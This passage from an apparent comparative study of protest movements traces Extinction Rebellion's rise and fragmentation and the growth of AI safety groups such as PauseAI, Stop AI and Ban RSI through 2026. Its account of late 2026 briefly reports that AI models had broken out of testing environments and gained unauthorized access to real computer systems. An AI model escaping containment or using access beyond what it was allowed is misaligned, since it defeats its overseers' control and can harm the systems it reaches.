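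The German party lost members much more slowly than it lost voters. It still had 24,438 members in January 2015, according to Kling and colleagues, about twice as many as before the Berlin election. Such totals include people who had stopped paying dues. They can also hide a lot of turnover, which is why studies of retention in other parties follow individual members. By September 2026, the party's membership had fallen to 4,057.

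## Extinction Rebellion in Britain since 2018

On 31 October 2018, about 1,000 people gathered outside Parliament in London, heard a "Declaration of Rebellion" against the British government and blocked the road. Police arrested fifteen of them. The organizers called themselves Extinction Rebellion (XR) and wanted an emergency response to climate change. XR had no formal members to count, unlike the Pirate Parties, which had kept membership registers. Anyone who accepted XR's principles could protest under its name, even if almost everyone else in XR thought the protest was a bad idea.

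### How the founders designed it

Extinction Rebellion (XR) started as a campaign by Rising Up!, a small network of experienced activists whose earlier campaigns had mostly gone unnoticed. *Extinction Rebellion*, a chapter by Carvalho and Gardner for a handbook on climate action, traces it to a strategy paper that Roger Hallam, one of the network's founders, wrote in December 2017. Campaigners tended to believe that the full truth about climate change would make people switch off. Hallam accepted that most people might, but he thought it would frighten 1 to 5 per cent into acting. He wanted Rising Up! to ask those people to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison. Gail Bradbrook, another founder, thought the group needed more preparation first. The group's public talks in 2018 at first attracted few people who were not already activists. Then, in mid-October, George Monbiot mentioned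 the campaign in the *Guardian*, and the American senator Bernie Sanders shared the article.

XR wanted the government to meet three demands: tell the truth about the climate, cut net carbon emissions to zero by 2025 while halting the loss of wildlife, and set up a citizens' assembly to decide how. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random to be representative of the population. Because of the third demand, XR did not have to write its own policies on energy or taxes, the kind of work that had divided the German Pirates.

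The ten principles mostly concerned conduct. For example, they committed supporters to nonviolence and to not blaming individuals. One set the goal of mobilizing 3.5 per cent of the population, which in Britain is more than two million people. The founders took this figure from research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on civil resistance to authoritarian governments. Critics whom Carvalho and Gardner cite object that XR treated the figure as a law of nature and applied it to a democracy. The criticism seems fair, though XR never came close to testing the theory. In the history on its website, XR puts the number who protested in London in 2019 at 10,000.

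Mass arrest was the main tactic. Hallam wanted to block a capital city with so many people that the authorities would face "a fundamental dilemma". The police could either let the blockade continue or arrest thousands of protesters, which would fill the cells, tie up officers and generate news. The plan needed far more people willing to face arrest than earlier environmental direct action, which small groups of friends had usually carried out by surprise.

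To find them, XR made it very easy to take part. Supporters formed local groups, working groups called "circles", and "affinity groups" of about eight to twelve people who protested together. A circle could approve a proposal if its members considered it "safe enough to try", even if some would have preferred something else. Nobody needed permission to use the name. The founders had settled on this rule before XR drew crowds, since the RisingUp! network already let anyone who followed its ten principles act in its name in March 2018 (RisingUp!, 2018). This openness helped XR spread quickly. By June 2021, Carvalho and Gardner had counted 1,165 local groups in 79 countries, 420 of them in the United Kingdom.

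### The April 2019 protests

On 15 April 2019, XR supporters began occupying Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus, Marble Arch and Parliament Square. The protest lasted about ten days, and police made 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people.

XR said 10,000 people had pledged support before the protests and 40,000 had by 24 April (Dugmore, 2019, *Support for Extinction Rebellion has quadrupled since they blockaded London*). Three weeks later, XR's *Newsletter 21* (2019) claimed 60,000 "new rebels" since the protests began. XR had no membership, so these figures count people who had offered support, many of whom may never have attended a meeting.

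ZNetwork reports that almost £200,000 was raised in nine days, while Extinction Rebellion's *Update #6* (2019) puts the total at almost £300,000. Most donations were small. A second round of London protests in October brought in much more. May's *Extinction Rebellion crowdfunder nears £1m* (2019) reports that one appeal passed £930,000 in just over a week. Press attention also grew. A count commissioned by Climate Home News, reported in *Extinction Rebellion at a crossroads*, found 5,889 articles about the group during the April protests and more than 20,000 in October.

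Politicians responded to the April protests with partial concessions. Parliament declared a climate emergency, and the government adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050, 25 years later than XR wanted. Six parliamentary committees set up a citizens' assembly, but its recommendations were not binding. David Meyer's work on the Nuclear Freeze suggests that such concessions make it harder to mobilize people again. But the October protests were larger than April's, so if the concessions had this effect, it took more than six months to appear.

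### Who took part

The founders wanted to recruit beyond the usual environmental activists, including people on the political right. Saunders, Doherty and Hayes (2020), in *A New Climate Movement?*, surveyed the crowds in London in April and October to find out whether the founders had succeeded. Their teams approached people at the protest sites, interviewed every fifth one, and handed out leaflets with a link to a longer questionnaire. They completed 303 interviews and received 232 questionnaires. They also gathered information on 213 people charged after the April protests, mostly by attending court hearings.

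Only about one in seven people who took a leaflet filled in the questionnaire. This would normally be a serious weakness, but interviewers also asked about ten of the same questions, so the answers could be compared. Those who completed the questionnaire were older than the crowd as a whole but similar in the other respects compared, such as education and past protests.

About 10 per cent of respondents had never been on a demonstration before, twice the share at two climate marches in 2009 and 2010. XR's crowd might have been expected to be more experienced, since XR was inviting arrest and the earlier marches were conventional. About half of respondents had been on five or fewer demonstrations, but almost a fifth had been on more than 20. Of the 94 defendants the researchers watched plead guilty, only two had previous convictions for protest.

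In other respects XR had recruited familiar kinds of people. About 85 per cent had a degree or were studying for one, roughly twice the national figure. Almost two-thirds called themselves middle class and 10 per cent working class, whereas about half of Britons call themselves working class. Police records show that 90 per cent of those arrested in April described themselves as white.

The survey's political results were even more lopsided. Of the respondents, 59 per cent identified most closely with the Green Party and 16 per cent with Labour, and only two people said they had voted Conservative in 2017. XR had not attracted supporters from across the parties, even though it called itself "beyond politics" and endorsed nobody at the December 2019 election. Activists dressed as bees glued themselves to the campaign buses of the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats to show that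 they were "bee-yond politics".

The April survey was done on the first day of the protests, so it covers people who came before most of the publicity. The October survey better reflects the crowd after the surge, and it found almost the same proportion of first-time protesters (11 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in April). XR seems to have grown without changing much, although the samples are too small to detect a modest shift.

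The October crowd was better connected, however. The share of respondents who said fellow members were their most important source of information about the protest rose from 6 per cent in April to 28 per cent in October. Nearly a third of the October respondents had also protested in April. This is evidence that some people stayed, but we can't tell from it what share of the April crowd returned.

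Sian Vaughan, a retired head teacher from Pembrokeshire who wrote an afterword to the survey, was one of those who stayed. She had been on three demonstrations before she travelled to London in April with a tent and a one-way coach ticket. The police arrested her twice. She then helped to set up a local group, trained other people and returned in October, when the police arrested her again. She wrote that afterwards she despaired at how little the government and the media had responded.

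### The train protest at Canning Town

During the October protests, one affinity group planned to stop trains in east London at rush hour. According to Dazed, the group had formed in November 2018, so its founding members had joined the movement before the surge.

The group announced its plan on Tuesday 15 October, and most other supporters objected. In a poll on the messaging app Telegram, 73 per cent of 3,754 respondents opposed the action in all circumstances, according to Left Foot Forward. (The Independent gives 72 per cent of slightly more responses.) Telegram polls attract people with strong feelings, but a meeting of about 1,500 supporters in Trafalgar Square on the Wednesday reached the same conclusion, and one person there called the decision "overwhelming". The team that supported people facing prison passed these objections to the planners. Some planners withdrew, and the others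 went ahead.

On the morning of 17 October, protesters climbed onto trains at Stratford, Canning Town and Shadwell. At Canning Town, angry commuters dragged two of them off the roof of a train, and footage spread widely.

Extinction Rebellion's *Today's tube action* (2019), an unusually frank explanation published that day, says that "very few people in XR wanted this to happen" but that XR's way of organizing meant "it happened all the same". After two earlier controversies, XR had begun to require other teams to review proposals for national protests, but the train group was acting as a local group, so the requirement did not apply. The group had not clearly broken any of XR's ten principles either, since climbing on a train is disruptive but not violent. People could express disapproval through the poll and the meeting, but neither had the power to withdraw the group's right to use the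 name.

XR's weakness differed from the one that had damaged SDS, where a small, organized group could take control by winning votes at open meetings. In XR a small group could lose every vote and still represent the organization on the evening news. Newcomers did not cause the problem at Canning Town, and many had probably voted against the action, but the protest would have attracted much less attention if the surge had not made XR famous.

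One immediate consequence was that XR cancelled a planned protest at Gatwick Airport. It is harder to measure how much public support XR lost, because YouGov asked different questions before and after Canning Town. In the first week of October, it found that 53 per cent of Britons already opposed XR's protests and 37 per cent supported them. After Canning Town, it found that people sympathized more with the delayed commuters than with the protesters.

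The choice of target did particular harm. David Lammy, a Labour MP, pointed out that the protesters had obstructed people travelling in an environmentally sound way. The Nation's *Extinction Rebellion’s Long Overdue Reckoning With Race* adds that many of the passengers were working-class people of colour whose employers might penalize them for being late.

XR apologized to the passengers and promised to take better account of feedback. It still says on its website that people may act in the name of Extinction Rebellion if they pursue its three demands and follow its principles, and the train protesters could have claimed to be doing both.

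### The argument over a fourth demand

XR's relationship with the police had long troubled some of its supporters. Protesters who volunteered for arrest sometimes made a show of friendliness towards officers, which alienated black and Asian activists whose communities had much worse experiences of policing. The American branch of XR added a fourth demand, for a transition that put racial and indigenous justice first, and several local groups in Britain adopted a similar demand.

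The argument became more urgent in the summer of 2020, when the Black Lives Matter protests reached Britain. According to the Financial Times' *XR sees funding return as it tries to find its feet*, two-thirds of members polled in June favoured a demand about justice. Global Justice Rebellion, an affiliate that supported the change, informally polled more than 1,500 people and found almost 80 per cent in favour. Supporters of the demand admitted this poll had flaws. XR UK did not add the demand, but it apologized for its past attitude to the police and said it was "sorry this recognition comes so late".

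The argument against a fourth demand was that left-wing causes might put off the conservatives XR's founders hoped to attract. The 2020 survey weakens this argument a little, because XR had so few Conservative supporters to lose, but a fourth demand could still have deterred future recruits. It was also unclear who had the right to decide. XR told its supporters that it had no hierarchy, but members described a "core" of mostly white, middle-class organizers with far more influence than anyone else. Daze Aghaji, an XR spokesperson, partly blamed the speed of growth, telling The Nation that "we became a bit too big too early" and that the group did not have time to mature.

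XR UK still lists three demands, but their wording has changed. The first now mentions the injustice of climate change and "its historic roots". The second calls for immediate action but no longer gives a date for net zero; the earlier target, 2025, has passed. The third asks for an assembly on "Climate and Ecological Justice".

### Money and the pandemic

XR spent its new money quickly. By early 2020 about 150 people were receiving living expenses of up to £400 a week. At the maximum rate, these payments would have totalled £60,000 a week and used up the £930,000 from October in less than four months. Andrew Medhurst, who worked on XR's finances, told the Financial Times that by February "it was clear we were living beyond our means".

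The first Covid-19 lockdown began in March 2020, just as XR's money ran out. Donations dried up, and in April XR stopped the payments. The pandemic was especially damaging to XR because its main tactic was to gather crowds and invite arrest. Members of a lobbying group could write to MPs from home, but as Medhurst said, civil disobedience "needs some action on the streets". XR would have had to cut its spending even without the lockdown, though it might have raised more money through another large protest.

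In September 2020 XR returned to the streets with far fewer people. Its supporters blockaded three newspaper printing sites, and the government considered classifying XR as an organized crime group. Medhurst said such threats were useful for fundraising, much as official denunciations had brought SDS new members. The summer's crowdfunding appeal raised more than £240,000, only about a quarter of what the previous October's appeal had raised.

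XR UK now spends around £500,000 a year on its basic activities, according to Extinction Rebellion's *Finance and Fundraising*. Its list of local groups shrank from 420 in June 2021 to 230 in May 2024. Carvalho and Gardner suspect that XR removed inactive groups from its worldwide list during this period, so some of the British groups had probably stopped meeting well before they came off the list.

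### The more disruptive activists leave

Hallam had left XR by the summer of 2020. He founded a party called Beyond Politics, which wanted to bring down the government. Its supporters took food from supermarkets to give to the poor. Others left because XR was already too alarming for them. Zion Lights, a former spokesperson, criticized it that September for "scaremongering rather than inspiring".

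Insulate Britain appeared in 2021 and blocked motorways to demand better home insulation. Just Stop Oil followed in 2022, demanding that the government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. It became famous when two supporters threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Both groups overlapped with XR in people and tactics, though some activists dispute that they were offshoots.

Just Stop Oil was much more centralized than XR, and one activist who had belonged to both groups told Carvalho and Gardner that it at least "isn't pretending to be non-hierarchical". A central leadership could choose the targets and prevent a repeat of Canning Town, but it had to find people willing to accept heavier penalties. The group recruited mainly from the most committed part of the climate movement and saw itself as the movement's radical flank.

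Zald and Ash predict that when a group settles down, its most impatient members may form a splinter group. Here, though, Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil were both active before XR gave up mass disruption. Their departure may have made that change easier, since many of the people most likely to object already had another group to join.

### "We Quit"

On New Year's Eve 2022, Extinction Rebellion UK published a statement headlined *WE QUIT*, but the group resolved only to "temporarily shift away from public disruption as a primary tactic". For the coming year it would "prioritise attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks".

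XR said that emissions were still rising and very little had changed in four years. It also wanted to attract people who had disliked its earlier protests, according to CNN (2023). XR spokeswoman Marijn van de Geer agreed with a television interviewer that the tactics had alienated the public, The Canary reports.

The law was also changing. E-mc2.gr's *Extinction Rebellion announces move away from disruptive tactics* explains that the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act of 2022 had given the police greater powers to restrict disruptive protests. A further bill, which became law in May 2023, created offences of interfering with key national infrastructure and of "locking on", meaning attaching oneself to a person, object or building. XR had made these methods popular. Its founders had relied on large numbers of ordinary people accepting arrest, and in 2019 the courts had usually given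 them minor penalties. Tougher laws made it much harder to ask people to take that risk. The effect of the laws is difficult to separate from that of XR's unpopularity, because both gave the group reason to move away from disruption.

The new approach led to The Big One, a lawful gathering around Parliament that began on 21 April 2023 and lasted four days. XR hoped for more than 100,000 people, ten times its own figure for the 2019 protests. According to the New York Review of Books, the organizers compared it to the demonstrations that preceded the fall of the Berlin Wall. A crowd that size could show that XR had support beyond those willing to face arrest. But it gave the government no dilemma of the kind Hallam had planned, because ministers could leave a lawful crowd alone until it went home.

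Activists disagreed about the change. In *RESPONSE TO XR UK’S ‘WE QUIT’ ANNOUNCEMENT*, Extinction Rebellion NYC credited large-scale disruption with a key role in making people aware of the climate crisis. Just Stop Oil continued to disrupt sporting events and traffic, and its supporters thought the movement would lose its urgency without such disruption. XR's supporters replied that people who had already heard the warning now needed a protest they were willing to join. A veteran activist writing in The Conversation was unsurprised by the episode, because groups of this kind rarely last more than a few years.

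Carvalho and Gardner cite an analysis of British newspapers that found coverage of XR was no more favourable after it announced its new tactics. This result is disappointing for a group trying to win back people it had annoyed, though it doesn't show whether XR became easier to join. The change was announced as temporary but has largely lasted. XR now says on its website that its actions focus on politicians, fossil fuel companies and the firms that finance and insure them, and that many supporters choose not to risk arrest. It has also looked beyond the climate, and plans a march on AI in December 2026.

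## AI safety groups, 2023 to 2026

Several smaller groups were campaigning about AI before Extinction Rebellion. Since 2023, they have been trying to stop or slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. They believe that companies may build it within years, that nobody knows how to control it, and that it could kill everyone. Researchers had long argued about this danger, mostly among themselves, but the new groups wanted ordinary people to join, march and write to politicians.

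For most of the three years from 2023, very few people paid attention to AI safety groups. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from a leading AI company and his warning spread worldwide. Much of the evidence about what followed comes from campaigners' websites and news reports of single protests, so it is a better guide to what people demanded than to how many took part.

### The groups and their demands

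Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on the chat platform Discord. PauseAI wants a pause on developing advanced general-purpose AI, eventually backed by a binding international treaty. By mid-2026 it had more than fifteen national groups, including those in Britain, France, Germany and Australia. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders.

The fullest account of PauseAI is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes. They call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would support a better measure if one appeared. They chose to demand a pause because they think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and can't rally behind a list of policy options.

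ControlAI mainly briefs politicians and asks them to support a ban on superintelligence. According to da Rui and Fournes, ControlAI and PauseAI need each other. A good briefing may convince a member of the European Parliament, but she has little reason to act if her constituents never mention the subject. They say that one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

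Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. The group wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and its supporters break the law to get attention, for example by blocking the doors of AI companies.

Irreplaceable is newer and comes from a different part of politics. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour union leaders launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to win federal legislation. "Freeze AI Now" sounds much like a call for a pause, but Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page also cites lost jobs, stolen creative work, climate damage and surveillance. Someone who joined over any of these might be content with a law that did nothing about superintelligence.

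### Before the surge

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. Over the next three years the organization ran on less than $600,000 in total. Extinction Rebellion raised more than that in just over a week in October 2019.

By mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes admit that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in, though some branches had room. PauseAI was therefore short of capacity even before a surge in attention. It also expected to run out of money in October 2026. It needed $300,000 a year to keep going and about $1 million a year to grow as planned.

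In early 2025, when Joseph Miller began to spend most of his time on PauseAI's British branch, the branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in what PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest up to then.

That comparison slightly overstates PauseAI UK's growth. It organized the march with other groups, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns against harms that AI is already causing. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug each brought about half of the crowd, so PauseAI UK's share was 150 or slightly more, roughly three times its previous largest turnout. The total is also uncertain, since Pull the Plug put it at 500.

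Far fewer people did the work between protests. About 20 volunteers gave PauseAI UK more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 turned up fairly reliably when asked. The branch cost about £100,000 a year to run. Miller estimated that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months, but cautioned against taking the exact figure seriously. One protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he had been too busy to organize it properly.

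PauseAI's numbers also fall steeply as the commitment rises. The group claims thousands of supporters and volunteers. Its first campaign across twelve national groups, in early 2026, produced thousands of emails to politicians and thousands of petition signatures. Its software lets a supporter send a personalized email in under a minute, so these totals mostly count people who gave the campaign very little time. PauseAI France, the first branch to support itself, had just over a hundred paying members.

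PauseAI's leaders expected a surge and were trying to prepare for it. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler for an event that suddenly brings far more people into a movement than it normally has. They argue that only an existing organization can turn such a moment into political change. PauseAI had built a system for responding quickly to news and had used it once, when the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos. Da Rui and Fournes wrote this about four months before the money was due to run out, and the surge came when one month was left.

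### The Stop AI alarm and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Before then, two incidents had led people to associate the protest groups with violence. In November 2025, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco and "murder people", according to Fortune (2026). The allegation was about one man, but he had co-founded Stop AI.

Kirchner's connection to PauseAI was older and weaker. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Fortune about Kirchner and Reichstadter that she had "kicked them out". She said they had wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI explicitly rejects. The dispute was about tactics such as blockades, and it doesn't show that anyone foresaw a threat to kill.

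In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Fortune then profiled PauseAI and Stop AI as groups "facing questions" about the attack. Those questions do not establish that the attacker belonged to either group. PauseAI recruits through an online chat server, and a suspect's name there would be much weaker evidence of a tie to the group than Kirchner's role in founding Stop AI.

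PauseAI's leaders took the danger to their reputation seriously. In the appeal they published a few weeks later, da Rui and Fournes list association with violence among the main ways the movement could fail, and say it would be "catastrophic" for the organization not to react fast. Their policy is to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence and refuse to ally with them. They are also wary of the wider anti-AI scene, which they describe as inflammatory and occasionally violent.

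Both incidents happened before September 2026, so the people who joined in the surge had no part in them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though that figure probably counts views rather than separate readers.

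Almost nobody outside the industry had heard of Coxon before he quit Anthropic. Nine days later, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described him as the face of AI safety and said that old worries had "exploded into the global consciousness". *Time* put the subject on its cover, and *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credited his resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety.

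People still working at the companies then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we need to slow down". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace. Later that autumn, the organizers of a petition campaign could say that the heads of all four leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and that more than 1,300 of their employees had asked governments to make one possible.

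None of the earlier cases has a parallel to this; the planters' lobby, for example, never asked Parliament to restrain it. Support from inside the industry made the warning much harder to dismiss as outsiders' fantasy. It could also have discouraged protest, as David Meyer argues official reassurance does, because some people who read that the companies themselves wanted to slow down may have felt less need to march.

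Coxon's resignation was the trigger event, but interest was already growing. Over the summer, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Irreplaceable had launched in August. Some of what happened in the autumn would probably have happened without the resignation.

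### Signatures

Team Human, a campaign led by online video creators, used the new interest to start a petition. Its *#TeamHuman* page asks visitors to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

The campaign advertises creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, including the science channels of Mark Rober (83 million) and Kurzgesagt (26 million). This total indicates how many people might hear about the petition, not how many have signed it. It also counts many viewers more than once because they subscribe to several of the channels.

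The creators gave quite different reasons for signing. The maker of Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cited the AI models that had escaped a test and hacked a company. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and was worried about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. People with any of these concerns can sign a single sentence about slowing down, just as farmers and bishops could both support Forsberg's brief proposal. But only the first reason is mainly about losing control of AI.

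The page also sets out a plan that goes further than the statement. It endorses a call for nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents. It proposes tracking the specialized chips used to train AI and setting up an international watchdog. Signers may not have read the plan, so their signatures are better evidence of support for a slowdown than for the plan's details.

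Similar caution applies to headlines such as Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026), published a week after Coxon's posts. Millions of people may back a demand, as McCarthy and Zald's adherents do, even if very few of them ever attend a meeting.

### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable organized the first national protest after Coxon's resignation, a "National Walkout to Freeze AI" on Tuesday 20 October, with rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If all 50 sites had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200. San Francisco may well have been untypical, but it is the centre of the AI industry, and this was a low turnout there after six weeks of worldwide publicity.

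Signs in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The speakers included Max Blair of Stop the AI Race, a group mainly concerned with the competition to build more powerful systems. The group is listed as a partner of Irreplaceable, alongside the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, National Nurses United and Public Citizen. Most of the partners are established progressive organizations that work on AI among several other issues.

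Irreplaceable claims the Nuclear Freeze as its model. Its website says that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". It does not mention that the campaign's influence is disputed. It also omits the two years of local organizing that preceded the rally, while Irreplaceable itself had existed for about two months.

### Two protests on 19 November

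On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and protesters with little in common apart from their target gathered in San Francisco and New York.

About a hundred people stood in the rain outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, according to AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). The local news site Mission Local reported more than 100. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) describes the crowd as AI researchers and community members. Coxon spoke at the protest. The protesters' main demand was a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds more powerful AI.

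Ban RSI, the campaign behind the rally, accepts that companies already use AI in their research. It would let large companies keep using today's models to help with AI research, but nothing more powerful. If a company finished a stronger model next spring, it could sell the model to hospitals or programmers, but its own researchers would have to keep using 2026 models to help design the next one. The company would build in safeguards against using the new model for AI research, much as companies now try to prevent hacking, and testers would try to break those safeguards.

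PauseAI demands a halt to the development of more advanced general-purpose systems. Ban RSI's preferred rule would let development continue at about its present speed but not accelerate. The campaign says a full, coordinated pause would be even better and presents its own proposal as an easier first step. Like Forsberg's freeze, the proposal would not take away anything people already have, which may make it easier to accept. It would also allow companies to use stronger models for research that makes AI safer without making it more powerful. That exception looks hard to police, because the same research can make AI both safer and more powerful.

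The day before the protest, one participant explained his reasons on LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated AI risk for many years. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) argued that Anthropic's leaders were badly overconfident about managing self-improving AI safely and were pushing OpenAI in the same direction. He wrote about Anthropic's employees as people he hoped to persuade and took care to describe how the criticism must look to them.

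By the afternoon most of the crowd had gone home, and supporters of Stop AI were blocking the front doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, and planned to release them with a ticket and a court date. Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience, including at a 2022 protest for abortion rights, so his arrest is not evidence that the surge had made anyone more radical.

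Protesters gathered outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York while Anthropic's executives rang the opening bell. Their organizations included Stop Funding Billionaires, Climate Defiance, the New York branches of the Sunrise Movement and the Democratic Socialists of America, and ACT UP, a group best known for its AIDS activism. Some held "Freeze AI" signs and others "Stop Tech Oligarchs", according to *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026).

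The protesters' main complaint was about money. Stop Funding Billionaires argued that early investors would cash out while index funds left ordinary people's retirement savings exposed to a crash. Protesters also objected to the military's use of Anthropic's models and to domestic surveillance. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police arrested at least four people who had tried to block the entrance.

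News summaries could easily merge the two events. The summary on KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) describes "anti-AI protests" in both cities over "AI risk". That fits the San Francisco crowd's demand reasonably well, although some of the protesters there build AI for a living or use it every day. It describes the other protest poorly, because that one was about pension funds.

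### The hunger strike

Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He called on the company to "stop doing RSI". According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), he also wanted it to stop training and developing AI, and to spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Several people joined him in fasting on Thanksgiving.

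These demands go much further than Ban RSI's, which says it is not asking any company to pause alone. But Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if Anthropic or anyone else met any one of them (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). One was to warn that AI might kill everyone. This gave the company a fairly easy way to end the protest, which is unusual for a hunger strike.

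At least three people in the movement had gone on hunger strike a year before the surge. In September 2025 Reichstadter fasted outside the same company, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). The cause was much better known by the time of the newer strike, but that strike did not set off a wave of imitators in its first ten days.

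Callender was still fasting on 2 December. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, used his case to point out a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Critics sometimes attribute that gap to insincerity. It could equally reflect a judgement that drastic measures would fail, and Extinction Rebellion's experience at Canning Town gives that judgement some support.

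### How much the groups grew

The available counts of protesters look like this:

| Date | Protest | People | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first protest | A handful | Pause |
| By early 2025 | PauseAI UK's largest protest | Fewer than 50 | Pause |
| February 2026 | London march | 300 to 500, about half with PauseAI | Pause, and action on present harms |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco site of the national walkout | About 24 | Freeze |
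| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's San Francisco offices | 100 or slightly more | Ban on self-improving AI |

Neither of the San Francisco protests after Coxon's resignation was as large as the London march seven months before the resignation. The comparison is imperfect because London has hosted the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, and the two San Francisco events took place on working days, one of them in the rain. The walkout also spread its supporters over many sites. Even so, SDS and Extinction Rebellion could bring thousands of people to one place within months of becoming famous. By these counts, attention to the AI safety groups rose enormously, but turnout at their protests rose only modestly, if at all.

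Sign-ups and donations may have followed a different pattern from protest attendance, because signing up or giving $20 takes less effort than standing outside an office on a weekday morning. PauseAI was recording about 200 volunteer applications a month before the surge, but it does not seem to have published a comparable figure since. A rise to, say, 2,000 a month would clearly be a surge. It might also mean that most applicants waited a long time for a reply, since the federation already had more newcomers than it could handle.

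### Who joined

People came to these protests for different reasons, even before September. In a reply to da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who joined cared much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. He saw a real danger that PauseAI could become simply an anti-AI group, and said its volunteers worked to keep extinction central when they spoke to politicians and journalists.

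PauseAI itself has invited some of this variety. One of its 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", used worries about employment to start conversations about catastrophe. Its leaders also report that people who came to the February march because of present harms agreed on a pause by the end of the day. This is encouraging for PauseAI if accurate, but the organizers were describing their own event, and a discussion at the end of a march mostly includes people who were willing to stay.

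Many of PauseAI's members in Britain were new to grassroots campaigning. Miller considered this an advantage because they seemed closer to the general public. Irreplaceable recruited through organizations whose supporters had marched many times. The newcomers that autumn therefore included both people new to protest and experienced activists new to AI. Experienced activists usually arrive with an organization, allies and firm ideas about who is to blame.

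All of this rests on the impressions of organizers and reporters. It is much weaker evidence than the 2019 survey of Extinction Rebellion's crowds.

### What is too recent to judge

Coxon resigned less than three months ago, so nobody can know before September 2027 what share of the people who joined in response are still active a year later. It is also too soon to say whether the publicity rescued PauseAI's finances, or whether Irreplaceable's partners will still care about AI once another issue becomes urgent. Callender's hunger strike had no outcome by early December. Ban RSI had scheduled its next rally for 7 December at the California State Capitol in Sacramento.

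PauseAI's rally of 21 November and a march due in London on 5 December offer a better test of turnout than the San Francisco protests, because London is the only city with a series of earlier counts. If Miller's rough rule of doubling every seven months still held, a crowd of 300 in February would grow to about 750 by early December without any help from Coxon. A march of that size would only continue the trend from before he resigned, even if it looked impressive beside the others.

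## What the surges did to organizations and how many newcomers stayed

The AI safety groups' newcomers joined less than three months ago, so it is too early to know how many will stay. The older cases cover a longer period, but their organizers counted different things. The same column of this table includes people who signed a slave-trade petition once and Freeze volunteers who may have worked for years.

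| | Before | Peak | Time between | Staff or organizers | A few years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade committee | 12 founders, 130 correspondents (1787) | About 390,000 signatures (1792) | 5 years | About 30 committee members | Stopped meeting for seven years, until 1804 |
| SDS | 2,500 members (December 1964) | 30,000 to 100,000 members (June 1969) | 4½ years | 12 to 15 office workers (1965) | Split; its successors had 2,000 to 3,000 members and 100 to 200 (1970) |
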